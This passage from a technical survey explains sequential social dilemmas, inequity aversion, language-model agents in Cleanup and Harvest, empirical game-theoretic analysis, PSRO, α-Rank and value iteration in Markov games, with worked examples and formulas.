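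### From policies to payoff tables

To estimate the payoffs in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from agents that had learned with plentiful apples and brief removals, and defecting policies from agents that had learned with scarce apples and long removals. They drew one policy of each kind for each player, matched them against each other for one episode, and entered the rewards in a 2×2 table. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, for each combination of regrowth time and removal time. For Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from versions of the game with a large radius and bonus, and the defecting policies from versions where both were small.

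Some versions of Gathering were not social dilemmas. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas. These involved greed, because an agent could remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. They also involved fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, which gave each of them some.

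Wolfpack produced all three classic types: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Only some versions of each of the two games had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The paper's introduction oversimplifies this by presenting, as the main result, that both games have these payoffs and that a matrix model would therefore treat them as the same situation.

### The effect of network size

The researchers then changed the agents instead of the games. With a larger neural network, agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

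Leibo and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how hard the policies are to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent does, whereas defecting requires aiming at a moving rival. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner, but hunting together takes coordination. In both games, the larger network made the harder policy easier to learn.

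A payoff table cannot represent how hard a policy is to learn, because its entries are the rewards of policies that agents have already learned. If a version of Gathering and a version of Wolfpack have the same $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$, the matrix model makes the same prediction for both, however hard it is to learn to aim in one or to coordinate in the other.

This argument requires the two payoff tables to be equal, but Wolfpack did not always produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. If a larger network simply makes agents better at earning reward, it could increase cooperation in a Stag Hunt and defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the payoffs alone would explain the reversal. Leibo and colleagues do not report the network comparison separately for versions in which both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their explanation is plausible,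 but the experiment does not separate it from the effect of the payoffs.

Two other changes to the agents each worked in the same direction in both games. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less, having had more practice at dodging the beam in Gathering and at coordinating in Wolfpack. More surprisingly, agents that cared more about future rewards defected more. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, patience supports cooperation because players can punish defection later. In Gathering, however, the benefit of defecting is delayed, since an agent spends time firing now and collects the extra apples later.

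### Would a simpler model do?

Leibo and colleagues argue that sequential dilemmas lead to different conclusions from matrix games. If the conclusions were the same, they write, Occam's razor would favour matrix games, even though they are less realistic. Agents often learn whether to cooperate while they are learning how to, and learning to cooperate may be difficult with a partner determined to defect. The researchers expect cooperation to be the default in situations like Gathering, because it is easier to learn, and defection to be the default in situations like Wolfpack.

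Leibo and colleagues deny that adjusting the payoffs in a matrix game can account for differences in how hard policies are to learn. They seem to be right, because the size of the adjustment depends on the learner. A modeller could subtract a penalty for learning a policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a penalty of 1.5 for learning to defect leaves a defector with 2.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against another defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. If the penalty applies to learning to cooperate instead, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. This reproduces the idea that agents favour the easier policy, but agents with small and large networks would need different tables for the same game, and the modeller would have to run the learning experiment to find out how much to subtract.

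The agents in these experiments were also simple. By default, their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the agents did not reason about each other's learning. Leibo and colleagues therefore say that their model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, not from conscious deliberation. Agents that can deliberate might find both policies easy to carry out, in which case the payoffs would matter more.

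### More than two players

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more players. With five players and two policies each, it has 32 combinations and 160 payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with a Schelling diagram. The diagram has two curves, $C(x)$ and $D(x)$, which show the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when $x$ of the other players cooperate. For five players, this takes only ten numbers.

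In this notation, a game with $N$ players is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- $C(N-1) > D(0)$: everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$: a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- $D(x) > C(x)$ when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

For the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, $C(0) = 0$, $C(1) = 3$, $D(0) = 1$ and $D(1) = 4$, so the defectors' curve is always higher. The definition omits the earlier requirement that mutual cooperation yield a higher average payoff than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.

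Hughes and colleagues introduced two five-agent games that later researchers have used widely. In Cleanup, agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from an orchard, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the growth of apples. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples can grow. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean up the waste before apples will grow, and this benefits everyone, including those who stay to collect apples. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals give up reward to provide something that everyone shares.

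Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to deplete a shared resource. An apple has a 5% chance per step of growing back in an empty spot if at least three apples hang nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. The average wait therefore rises from 20 steps to 200, and if agents pick a patch bare, it never recovers. In both games, agents can fine one another. A successful fine reduces the reward of the agent that imposes it by 1 and that of its target by 50.

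The researchers needed cooperators and defectors to draw the diagrams, so they produced them by changing the rules. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. The diagrams confirmed that both games were social dilemmas, but the curves depend on what the analyst counts as cooperation, as they do in the two-player games.

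Ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game. Hughes and colleagues then gave the agents an aversion to inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s own reward. The term with $a$ penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the term with $b$ penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Because agents collect apples at different times, the researchers applied the formula to running totals in which older rewards count for less.

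Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled on two regular cleaners. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those that took too much, although the group lost much of its reward to fines. The researchers attribute the difference to what cooperation involves in each game. An agent in Cleanup cooperates by cleaning, and it can quickly discover that this gives others more apples and so reduces its guilt. Cooperation in Harvest requires restraint, and an agent can learn from a fine exactly when it should have held back.

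As with network size in the 2017 experiments, the same change to the agents had different effects depending on what they needed to learn. Delaying the penalties for inequality eliminated the benefits, which supports this explanation.

### Unfamiliar partners and shared rewards

Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to one another. Melting Pot, a collection of games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, tests agents with partners they have never met. Du and colleagues explain that agents succeed with such partners only if they cooperate with those that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit them. A matrix game has no comparable test because it includes no earlier training with particular partners.

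Such experiments take a lot of computing time. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine social dilemmas, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of training on one of the simpler games took under 3 hours, compared with 150 to 1,300 hours for Melting Pot on the same hardware, depending on the software.

The results for independent learners agree with the earlier work. In Clean Up, the return was zero when each agent received only its own reward and about 970 when all agents shared a reward. In an open version of Harvest, sharing the reward raised the return from 67 to 420.

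In Clean Up, however, sharing rewards fully did not give the highest return. The return peaked at about 1,780, when each agent valued a reward to another agent half as much as its own. A fully common reward removes the incentive to free-ride, so incentives alone do not explain the lower return. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for each agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

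### Language models in the same games

Language models do not have to learn from scratch that cleaning is useful, but they may still be unable to do it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) placed seven copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in Cleanup. Over 5,250 decisions, the copies fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing. They never turned to face the waste, and they earned nothing. Reinforcement learning on the same single moves only raised the share of cleaning shots to 98.4%. In a matrix game, these agents would count as almost perfect cooperators.

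The agents became competent after Mao and Perrault trained them to choose among complete behaviours, such as cleaning a particular patch of waste, while ordinary software worked out the individual steps. In Cleanup, the trained agents divided into cleaners and eaters. The experiment shows that choosing to cooperate and being able to do so are separate problems. It does not test whether self-interested agents would cooperate, because the agents shared a team reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adds that agents in such games must learn when and where to cooperate, as well as whether to.

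The same study supports measuring behaviour separately from reward, as the 2017 experiments did. In a cooking game, one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle, and the team still earned a high reward. In Harvest, the agents became much better at preserving apple patches while their reward hardly changed.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) removed most of the difficulty of execution by having two strong language models write policies as computer programs. Ten agents ran the same program in Gathering and Cleanup, and the model revised it after seeing the results. When the model saw only the average reward, it wrote elaborate combat routines for Gathering, so aiming a beam was apparently not an obstacle. When it also saw measures such as equality and peace, it divided the map into territories and wrote no attacks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two kinds of feedback led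 to almost the same efficiency in Gathering, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step. However, because all ten agents shared a program, none could gain by defecting alone.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested self-interest more directly in *OpenSocialJax*. They placed five copies of a language model in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules and told each copy that only its own score counted. Each group played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and the agents could carry notes from one trial to the next. To clean, an agent had to pick up two tools in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 possible orders had any effect.

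Practice at first improved cleaning, then often reduced it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, took 324 steps to clear its first waste in the first trial but 63 on average in later trials, and it cleaned more as it mastered the tools. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models learned the tools sooner, then cleaned less and earned less in later trials. Agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept their total cleaning high even as fewer of their copies cleaned, which is consistent with a division of labour. This pattern suggests that difficulty matters most while agents are learning to cooperate, and that the temptation to free-ride has more influence once they know how.

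In the Harvest-like game, every group eventually used up the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. It picked 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, against 35% to 52% for the others, although some of the others were at least as well informed about what the apples were worth. From the third trial on, most copies of Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that holding back was pointless because others would take the apples anyway.

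Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for these games by prompting copies of GPT-6-Luna to act either in the group's interest or only in their own. In the Harvest-like game, defectors earned a higher reward than cooperators however many others cooperated. The same was true in the Cleanup-like game when everyone else cooperated, but when no one else did, an agent did better by cooperating, because apples grew only if someone cleaned.

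These diagrams fit what happened when five different models played together. In the Cleanup-like game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. It earned much less than it had among its own copies, but the orchard kept producing. In the Harvest-like game, it gave up restraint and earned about as much as the others. Even a simple comparison of payoffs can therefore be informative about capable agents, as long as it covers policies they can carry out. The type of dilemma may still depend on how researchers obtain those policies. In *SocialJax*, where the cooperators had trained on a common reward, Harvest showed fear but no greed. The two versions also have different rules, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

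Group size also affects cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the spread of strategies from three language models in three social dilemmas. Larger groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off in all three dilemmas, while groups of four preserved some cooperation in two of them.

In this newer work, more capable models are not consistently more or less cooperative. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model in both OpenSocialJax games and sustained the orchard longest. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason often fail to sustain cooperation in a public goods game where conventional models do better. It also cites earlier work in which smaller models overused a shared resource. This fits the 2017 finding that more capable learners may cooperate more in one game and less in another. But the cause may be different,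 since contributing to a public good in a text-based game takes little skill. These comparisons are also between different models, not between two sizes of the same network, so they do not replicate the reversal that Leibo and colleagues found.

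## Payoff matrices estimated from trained policies

A matrix is more useful for studying learning agents when each row and column stands for a whole trained policy instead of a single action. The analyst runs the policies against each other and enters the average rewards in the cells. Leibo and colleagues did this for the games Gathering and Wolfpack with two kinds of policy. The method also works with dozens of policies, and an algorithm can select which ones to train next.

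### Empirical games

Researchers call a matrix of this kind an empirical game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the idea to studies of auctions and supply chains around 2000. In 2002, William Walsh and colleagues were the first to argue explicitly for analysing the equilibria of payoff tables estimated by simulation. They studied pricing and bidding games with up to 20 agents, each using one of three hand-written rules. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the method further, and their work, which Wellman described in 2006, gave it the name empirical game-theoretic analysis.

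Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders who compete for three items, sold one after another. Each bidder always offers a fixed share (30%, 50% or 70%) of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. The researchers simulated each combination of these rules 10,000 times. When all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 at 50% and 28.9 at 70%. Bidding 30% is therefore an equilibrium, and the only one in which nobody randomises.

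The number of simulations grows quickly. With $n$ players and $k$ policies each, there are $k^n$ cells, so three players with 20 policies each need 8,000. If the game is symmetric, only the number of players using each policy matters, and the number of distinct combinations falls to

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n} = \binom{22}{3} = 1{,}540.$$

Even this can take a lot of computation. One run of a supply-chain game from a competition for trading agents took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, running each of 1,540 combinations once would take more than a year on a single processor. Checking whether one particular combination is an equilibrium takes much less computation, because it requires only that combination and the 3 × 19 = 57 others that can be reached when one player switches alone.

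The entries are also only estimates. If every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, then in any equilibrium of the estimated matrix, no player could really gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another listed policy. A standard statistical bound shows how many runs per cell are enough to guarantee this accuracy:

$$m \geq \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is the range of the payoffs, $K$ is the number of payoffs to estimate and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. For the 8,000-cell matrix, with payoffs between 0 and 100, an error of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 69,000 runs per cell.

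Such bounds are conservative. Wellman and colleagues estimated a 2×2 auction matrix from 20 runs per cell. A related bound allowed errors of up to 5.63, but the true gain from deviating from the equilibrium they found was only 0.01. They were a little lucky, since resampling their data suggested an average gain of 0.24. When they tested 100 random auction games with 100 runs per cell, many apparent equilibria were false, and most of these disappeared as they added runs.

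### Policy-space response oracles

Hand-written policies may omit the one that matters most. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm that adds policies automatically, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

1. Give each player one policy, such as choosing moves at random.
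2. Run every combination of the current policies and enter the average rewards in a matrix.
3. Solve the matrix to get a probability distribution over each player's policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from their distributions.
5. Add the new policies to the matrix and return to step 2.

Because the other players' policies stay fixed in step 4, training amounts to looking for a best response.

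PSRO extends the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. Double oracle solves the current matrix for a Nash equilibrium, adds each player's exact best response to it, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with only rock both add paper. Paper beats rock, so both play paper in the equilibrium of the new matrix. Both then add scissors, which completes the matrix, and the new equilibrium gives each move a probability of one third. No response does better against this equilibrium, so the algorithm stops.

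In this example, double oracle had to list every strategy in the game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues note in *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) that it always eventually finds an equilibrium of a finite game, but can take exponentially many rounds in games that unfold over time. The method saves work only if a small set of policies can represent the game.

Solving the matrix in other ways turns PSRO into other familiar methods. A distribution that puts equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour. One that puts all its weight on the policies still in training gives independent reinforcement learning.

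### When partners have trained separately

Lanctot and colleagues developed PSRO because independent learners can adapt too closely to the partners they trained with. To measure this effect, they trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. They then matched the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run and recorded the pair's combined reward. In the resulting matrix, the diagonal contains pairs that trained together. The drop from the average on the diagonal, $\bar{D}$, to the average elsewhere, $\bar{O}$, is

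$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

In laser tag, agents move around a grid with a limited view and score a point by hitting the other agent twice with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 points and other pairs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The losses were 62.5% and 71.7% on two larger maps, where agents saw a smaller share of the map. In a version of Gathering without the beam, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because agents did not need to coordinate to collect apples.

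They then tested a parallel approximation of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies per player simultaneously and never stores the full matrix. With ten levels of policies, it reduced the three laser-tag losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. (The averages printed for the middle map imply losses of about 61% and 13%, instead of 62.5% and 8.2%, but the improvement is large either way.)

In laser tag, agents trained by independent reinforcement learning cannot all be represented by a single row of a payoff matrix, because two such agents can earn very different rewards against the same opponent. If an analyst matches only agents that trained together, the estimated payoffs reflect both the game's reward structure and how well the agents have adapted to each other.

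### Exploitability and NashConv

To judge the result of such an algorithm, researchers ask how much players could gain by deviating from it. Lanctot and colleagues add up these gains in a measure called NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the players' strategy profile, and the maximum is over all of player $i$'s strategies in the full game. NashConv is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 2, because each player could gain 1 by defecting. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers usually call this quantity exploitability. They often call one player's term in the sum that player's regret, although it is calculated from a single profile rather than from past rounds.

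In a large game, nobody can compute the maximum gain exactly, so researchers train a policy to exploit the profile and measure how much it gains. The best possible policy gains at least as much, so the result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. If the trained policy gains nothing, the profile may be an equilibrium, or the training may have failed. An agent looking for the one rewarding series among 1,048,576 could easily miss it and make a very exploitable profile look stable. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a profile that nobody could improve on with the computing resources available.

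### What the method has achieved

Bighashdel and colleagues report that algorithms inspired by PSRO reached the best performance of their time in Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and in the video game StarCraft, where they convincingly beat human experts. Training against a varied population helps because the resulting policy is harder to beat with an unfamiliar strategy than one trained only against itself.

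Empirical games have also helped to explain behaviour, such as why agents in a 2003 trading competition tended to fall into ruinous price cutting. In 2021, researchers compared the equilibria of 36 versions of a simulated financial market, half of which included a trader who placed misleading orders. By recomputing the equilibrium for each version, they could see the effects of manipulation after other traders had adjusted to it, which they could not have done with fixed trading rules.

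The successes in Stratego and StarCraft are good evidence that the method can find strong policies in two-player zero-sum games, but weaker evidence that it can predict cooperation, where payoffs depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

### Missing policies

Suppose policy A beats policy B in a zero-sum game. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. With only these two policies, A is better whatever the opponent does, and both players using it is an equilibrium. Now add policy C, which beats A but loses to B. The row player's payoffs become:

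| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the new equilibrium, each player uses each policy a third of the time. The earlier 2×2 matrix was accurate, but it supported the wrong conclusion about the full game. If both players use A, NashConv is 2, because each could gain 1 by switching to C. An analyst who searched only the 2×2 matrix would have calculated it as 0.

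PSRO is designed to find policies like C, because C is the best response to A, but whether it succeeds depends on the training. The same limit applies to conclusions about cooperation. If nobody can gain by defecting in an empirical game, this shows only that none of the listed policies exploits the cooperators. In the auction example, the matrix showed that bidding 30% was better than bidding 50% or 70%, but not whether 20% would be better still.

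### Cycles and copies

A set of policies is non-transitive when the winners form a cycle, as A, B and C do. No single policy is then the strongest. Liu, Jia and colleagues argue in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) that a player needs a varied set of policies to avoid being exploited. Cycles also make policies hard to rank, because a policy's score depends on which opponents are in the matrix.

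For example, adding an exact copy of B to the matrix raises A's average payoff from 0 to 0.25, because A now beats two of the four policies in the columns. C's average falls to −0.25, and B's stays at 0. A now ranks first and C last, although the original policies and the rules of the game have not changed. Copies are common in practice, since a training run may produce many nearly identical policies.

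In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which scores policies by how they do against an equilibrium of the matrix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the example, A and C each have a probability of one third, and B and its copy share the remaining third. All four policies then score 0, so the copy no longer affects the ranking. But Nash averaging cannot rank policies in the equilibrium against each other, and adding a new policy such as C can still change every score.

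In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues studied popular two-player zero-sum games and found that cycles became less important as policies improved towards equilibrium play, a pattern they compared to a spinning top. A matrix built from half-trained agents may therefore contain many cycles that would be rare among strong agents.

Researchers can also encourage variety during training. Balduzzi and colleagues defined the empirical gamescape as the set of all payoff rows that a player can produce by mixing its policies. Adding a copy of B leaves this set unchanged, while adding C to A and B enlarges it. Liu and colleagues rewarded new policies for enlarging the gamescape and for reaching situations that earlier policies did not. In a football simulation, their population had a larger goal difference against opponents of various levels than populations trained with the other methods they tested.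 They also argued that exploitability is a poor measure of a whole population, because it measures only one mixture of the policies and the population may contain a better one.

### Alpha-Rank

Another way to rank policies is to ask which would last if agents kept switching to more successful ones. Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed α-Rank to do this in 2019. They wanted a single ranking even when a game has several equilibria or an equilibrium is computationally hard to find.

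In α-Rank, each player's place in the game belongs to a population of agents that all use the same policy. Occasionally, one agent tries a different policy, which either dies out or takes over the population. As Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain, the probability that it takes over is

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta f}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta f}},$$

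where $\Delta f$ is the new policy's payoff minus the old one's, $m$ is the size of the population and $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. When the payoffs are equal, $\rho$ is $1/m$. In a population of 50, that is 2%. If $\alpha \Delta f$ is 0.1, the probability rises to 9.6%, and if it is −0.1, it falls to 0.07%.

These probabilities define a random process that moves between combinations of policies. Each combination's score is the long-run share of time the process spends there. Researchers increase $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. At that point, almost every move maintains or raises the payoff of the player who switches, which connects α-Rank to sink equilibria, a solution concept based on such moves. For games with a single population, the method can also rank individual policies. Wellman and colleagues describe its use on 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved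 at different points in training. A version saved 99.4% of the way through came first, and one saved at 86.4% came fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer.

α-Rank treats A, B and C equally when each appears once. It does not remove the problem of copies, however. With strong selection and a second copy of B, the process spends 40% of its time at A and 20% at each of the other three policies. C loses to both copies of B, so the process leaves C twice as fast as it leaves A.

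Koliou and Vouros applied the method to agents that work together to colour a graph. They trained policies with several styles of play, simulated each combination to estimate the payoffs, and ranked the combinations. They wanted to help an agent choose a style for working with people or programs that had learned separately. This is a sensible use of a payoff matrix, because independent learners can do badly with unfamiliar partners.

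### The choice of solver

In the Stag Hunt, the predicted outcome can depend on the choice of solver. Suppose the two rows are trained policies for hunting together and hunting alone, and the payoffs are those in the earlier table. A Nash equilibrium solver may return any of the game's three equilibria. With strong selection, α-Rank divides nearly all its weight equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because a player who deviates from either one receives 1 less. So an analyst could report from the same matrix that these agents will cooperate, that they will defect, or that both are equally likely.

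In PSRO, the solver also affects which policies enter the matrix. The next policies train against cooperators if it returns mutual cooperation and against defectors if it returns mutual defection. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to a Nash equilibrium may fit that equilibrium too closely and do badly against other opponents, so their solver gives every policy a minimum probability.

In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, the best share of probability for the algorithm to spread evenly over all policies depended on the goal. Of the values tested, 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv, while 0.1 gave the best results against fixed opponents. It is therefore worth solving an empirical game in several ways before drawing conclusions about incentives from it.

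### What a flat matrix leaves out

In an ordinary empirical game, each policy is a single row, even if it makes thousands of decisions. This discards the order of play, so an empty threat can persist. In the market-entry game, if PSRO starts with an entrant that stays out and an incumbent that plans to fight, neither can gain by changing its policy, so the algorithm stops with a NashConv of zero.

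A flat matrix also prevents players from combining parts of different policies. A player with five rows chooses one for the whole episode. If it could choose again at each of ten decision points, it would have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations. In the Leduc experiments, PSRO and its parallel version improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, a method that learns an average policy for the whole game, but they ended up with higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neural fictitious self-play learns more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO mixes whole policies at the start. PSRO still won more against fixed opponents.

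### Putting the tree back

*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) replaces the matrix with a small game tree that keeps some of the order of play, so different combinations of policies can share data. In the paper's example, player 1 makes a choice, chance then produces A or B, and player 2 sees the result and responds. A matrix would contain player 1's average payoff over ten runs of one combination, which is 95.9. The tree separates the six runs with A, which average 97.5, from the four with B, which average 93.5.

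In another ten runs, with the same first choice but a different policy for player 2, A occurs five times. These runs don't measure player 1's payoff against the original policy, but they help to estimate how often A occurs. Over all 20 runs, A occurs 11 times, a frequency of 0.55, so the new estimate is 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

The researchers proved that if $c$ combinations share data in this way, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, so four combinations halve it. In all three games they tested, the trees gave more accurate payoffs than matrices estimated from the same number of runs, even when the trees included only one chance event. When PSRO used the trees instead of a matrix, the final regret was at least as low and the algorithm needed fewer rounds.

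These trees can grow quickly. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), each branch is a trained policy that a player follows until its next choice in the tree. Adding every new policy at every information set would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 information sets after five rounds. The researchers therefore added each policy at a limited number of information sets, favouring those where it seemed likely to bring the largest gain.

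The test was a bargaining game in which two players with private valuations divide five to seven items over up to five rounds. Each player also has a private outside offer to fall back on and can reveal whether its value is high or low. The tree version of PSRO did better than the matrix version even when it added each policy in only one place per PSRO iteration. Adding policies in four or eight places worked best. Adding them in more places made the tree cover more of the game, but the fixed number of simulations then left too few for each path.

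A tree also lets researchers exclude empty threats by training against a subgame-perfect equilibrium instead of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Konicki and colleagues compared the two methods. With four or eight additions per round, the subgame-perfect version approached zero regret faster, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons (p = 0.006, 0.007 and 0.021). The advantage appeared even when the researchers judged the result only as a Nash equilibrium, perhaps because strategies that rely on empty threats are easy to exploit in the full game. It was less consistent at other settings.

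In the market-entry game, a tree can therefore reveal the incumbent's threat only if it contains a policy that enters. If every simulated entrant stays out, the tree has no branch showing how the incumbent responds to entry.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium because subgame perfection is of limited use when players have private information. Like sequential equilibrium, perfect Bayesian equilibrium combines strategies with beliefs. At every information set, a player must choose well given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever those strategies can lead. A further condition restricts beliefs at points the strategies never reach, and it is weaker than the condition for sequential equilibrium but easier to check.

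Their algorithm adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker-like games. They ran it on about 2,000 empirical games generated from two versions of a card game with hidden information, and measured the most a player could gain by changing its action at a single information set. This maximum gain was between 0.007 and 0.011 on average, in games with payoffs of around 10. The algorithm usually took longer than the standard method, but not by an order of magnitude.

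The benefit for PSRO depended on the game. In a variant of the card game Goofspiel, where the second player cannot see the first player's current move, training against perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly reduced regret faster than training against Nash equilibria. In the bargaining game, neither was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest that the results differ because hidden information lasts throughout the Goofspiel variant, while in much of the bargaining game's tree the players have already revealed their signals, so nothing is hidden and beliefs make little difference.

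## Computing equilibria when a game has states

An analyst who knows the rules of a Markov game can solve a small matrix at each state instead of compressing whole episodes into the rows of one table. Each cell contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow. Solving the matrix gives the value of the current state, which is then used in the matrices of the states that lead to it. This method, backward induction with simultaneous moves, works when the two players' interests are exactly opposed but can fail otherwise.

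### Opposed interests

In the 1953 paper that introduced Markov games, Shapley proved that the method works for two-player zero-sum games. If the row player chooses $a$ and the column player chooses $b$, the value of state $s$ to the row player satisfies

$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\left[ r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s') \right],$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state and val is the most that the row player can guarantee itself in the matrix by randomising. Because $V$ appears on both sides, the analyst starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, solves the matrices, puts the results back in and repeats.

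For example, each night a thief tries one of two doors while a guard watches one of them. The left door yields 2 and the right door 1. If the guard is watching the door that the thief tries, the thief gets nothing and the game ends. Otherwise, the thief can return the next night. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thief's payoffs are:

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Thief tries left | 0 | 2 + 0.9V |
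| Thief tries right | 1 + 0.9V | 0 |

Starting from $V = 0$, successive passes give 0.67, 0.99 and 1.14, and the values converge to 1.28. In a single night's game, the thief would try the left door a third of the time. When future nights are included, the thief tries it 41% of the time, because staying free is worth the same behind either door, which makes the difference between the doors matter less.

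The passes always converge. If two guesses differ by at most $d$, the cells of their matrices differ by at most $\gamma d$, and the value of a zero-sum matrix cannot change by more than its cells do. Each pass therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error halves within 7 passes, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ within 69. The final matrices give each player an optimal policy that depends only on the current state (a stationary policy).

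Michael Littman turned this into a learning algorithm, minimax-Q, in 1994. The learner needs no model of the game. It estimates $Q(s,a,b)$, the value of each pair of actions in each state, and after a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$ it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \eta\left[ r + \gamma \operatorname{val}\big(Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big) - Q(s,a,b) \right].$$

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack used almost the same rule as minimax-Q, but they considered only their own actions and took the best one instead of solving a matrix. Littman compared the two approaches in a simplified football game on a grid. Ordinary Q-learning produced predictable policies that a specially trained opponent could beat every time, while the policies from minimax-Q were harder to exploit.

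### Mixed interests

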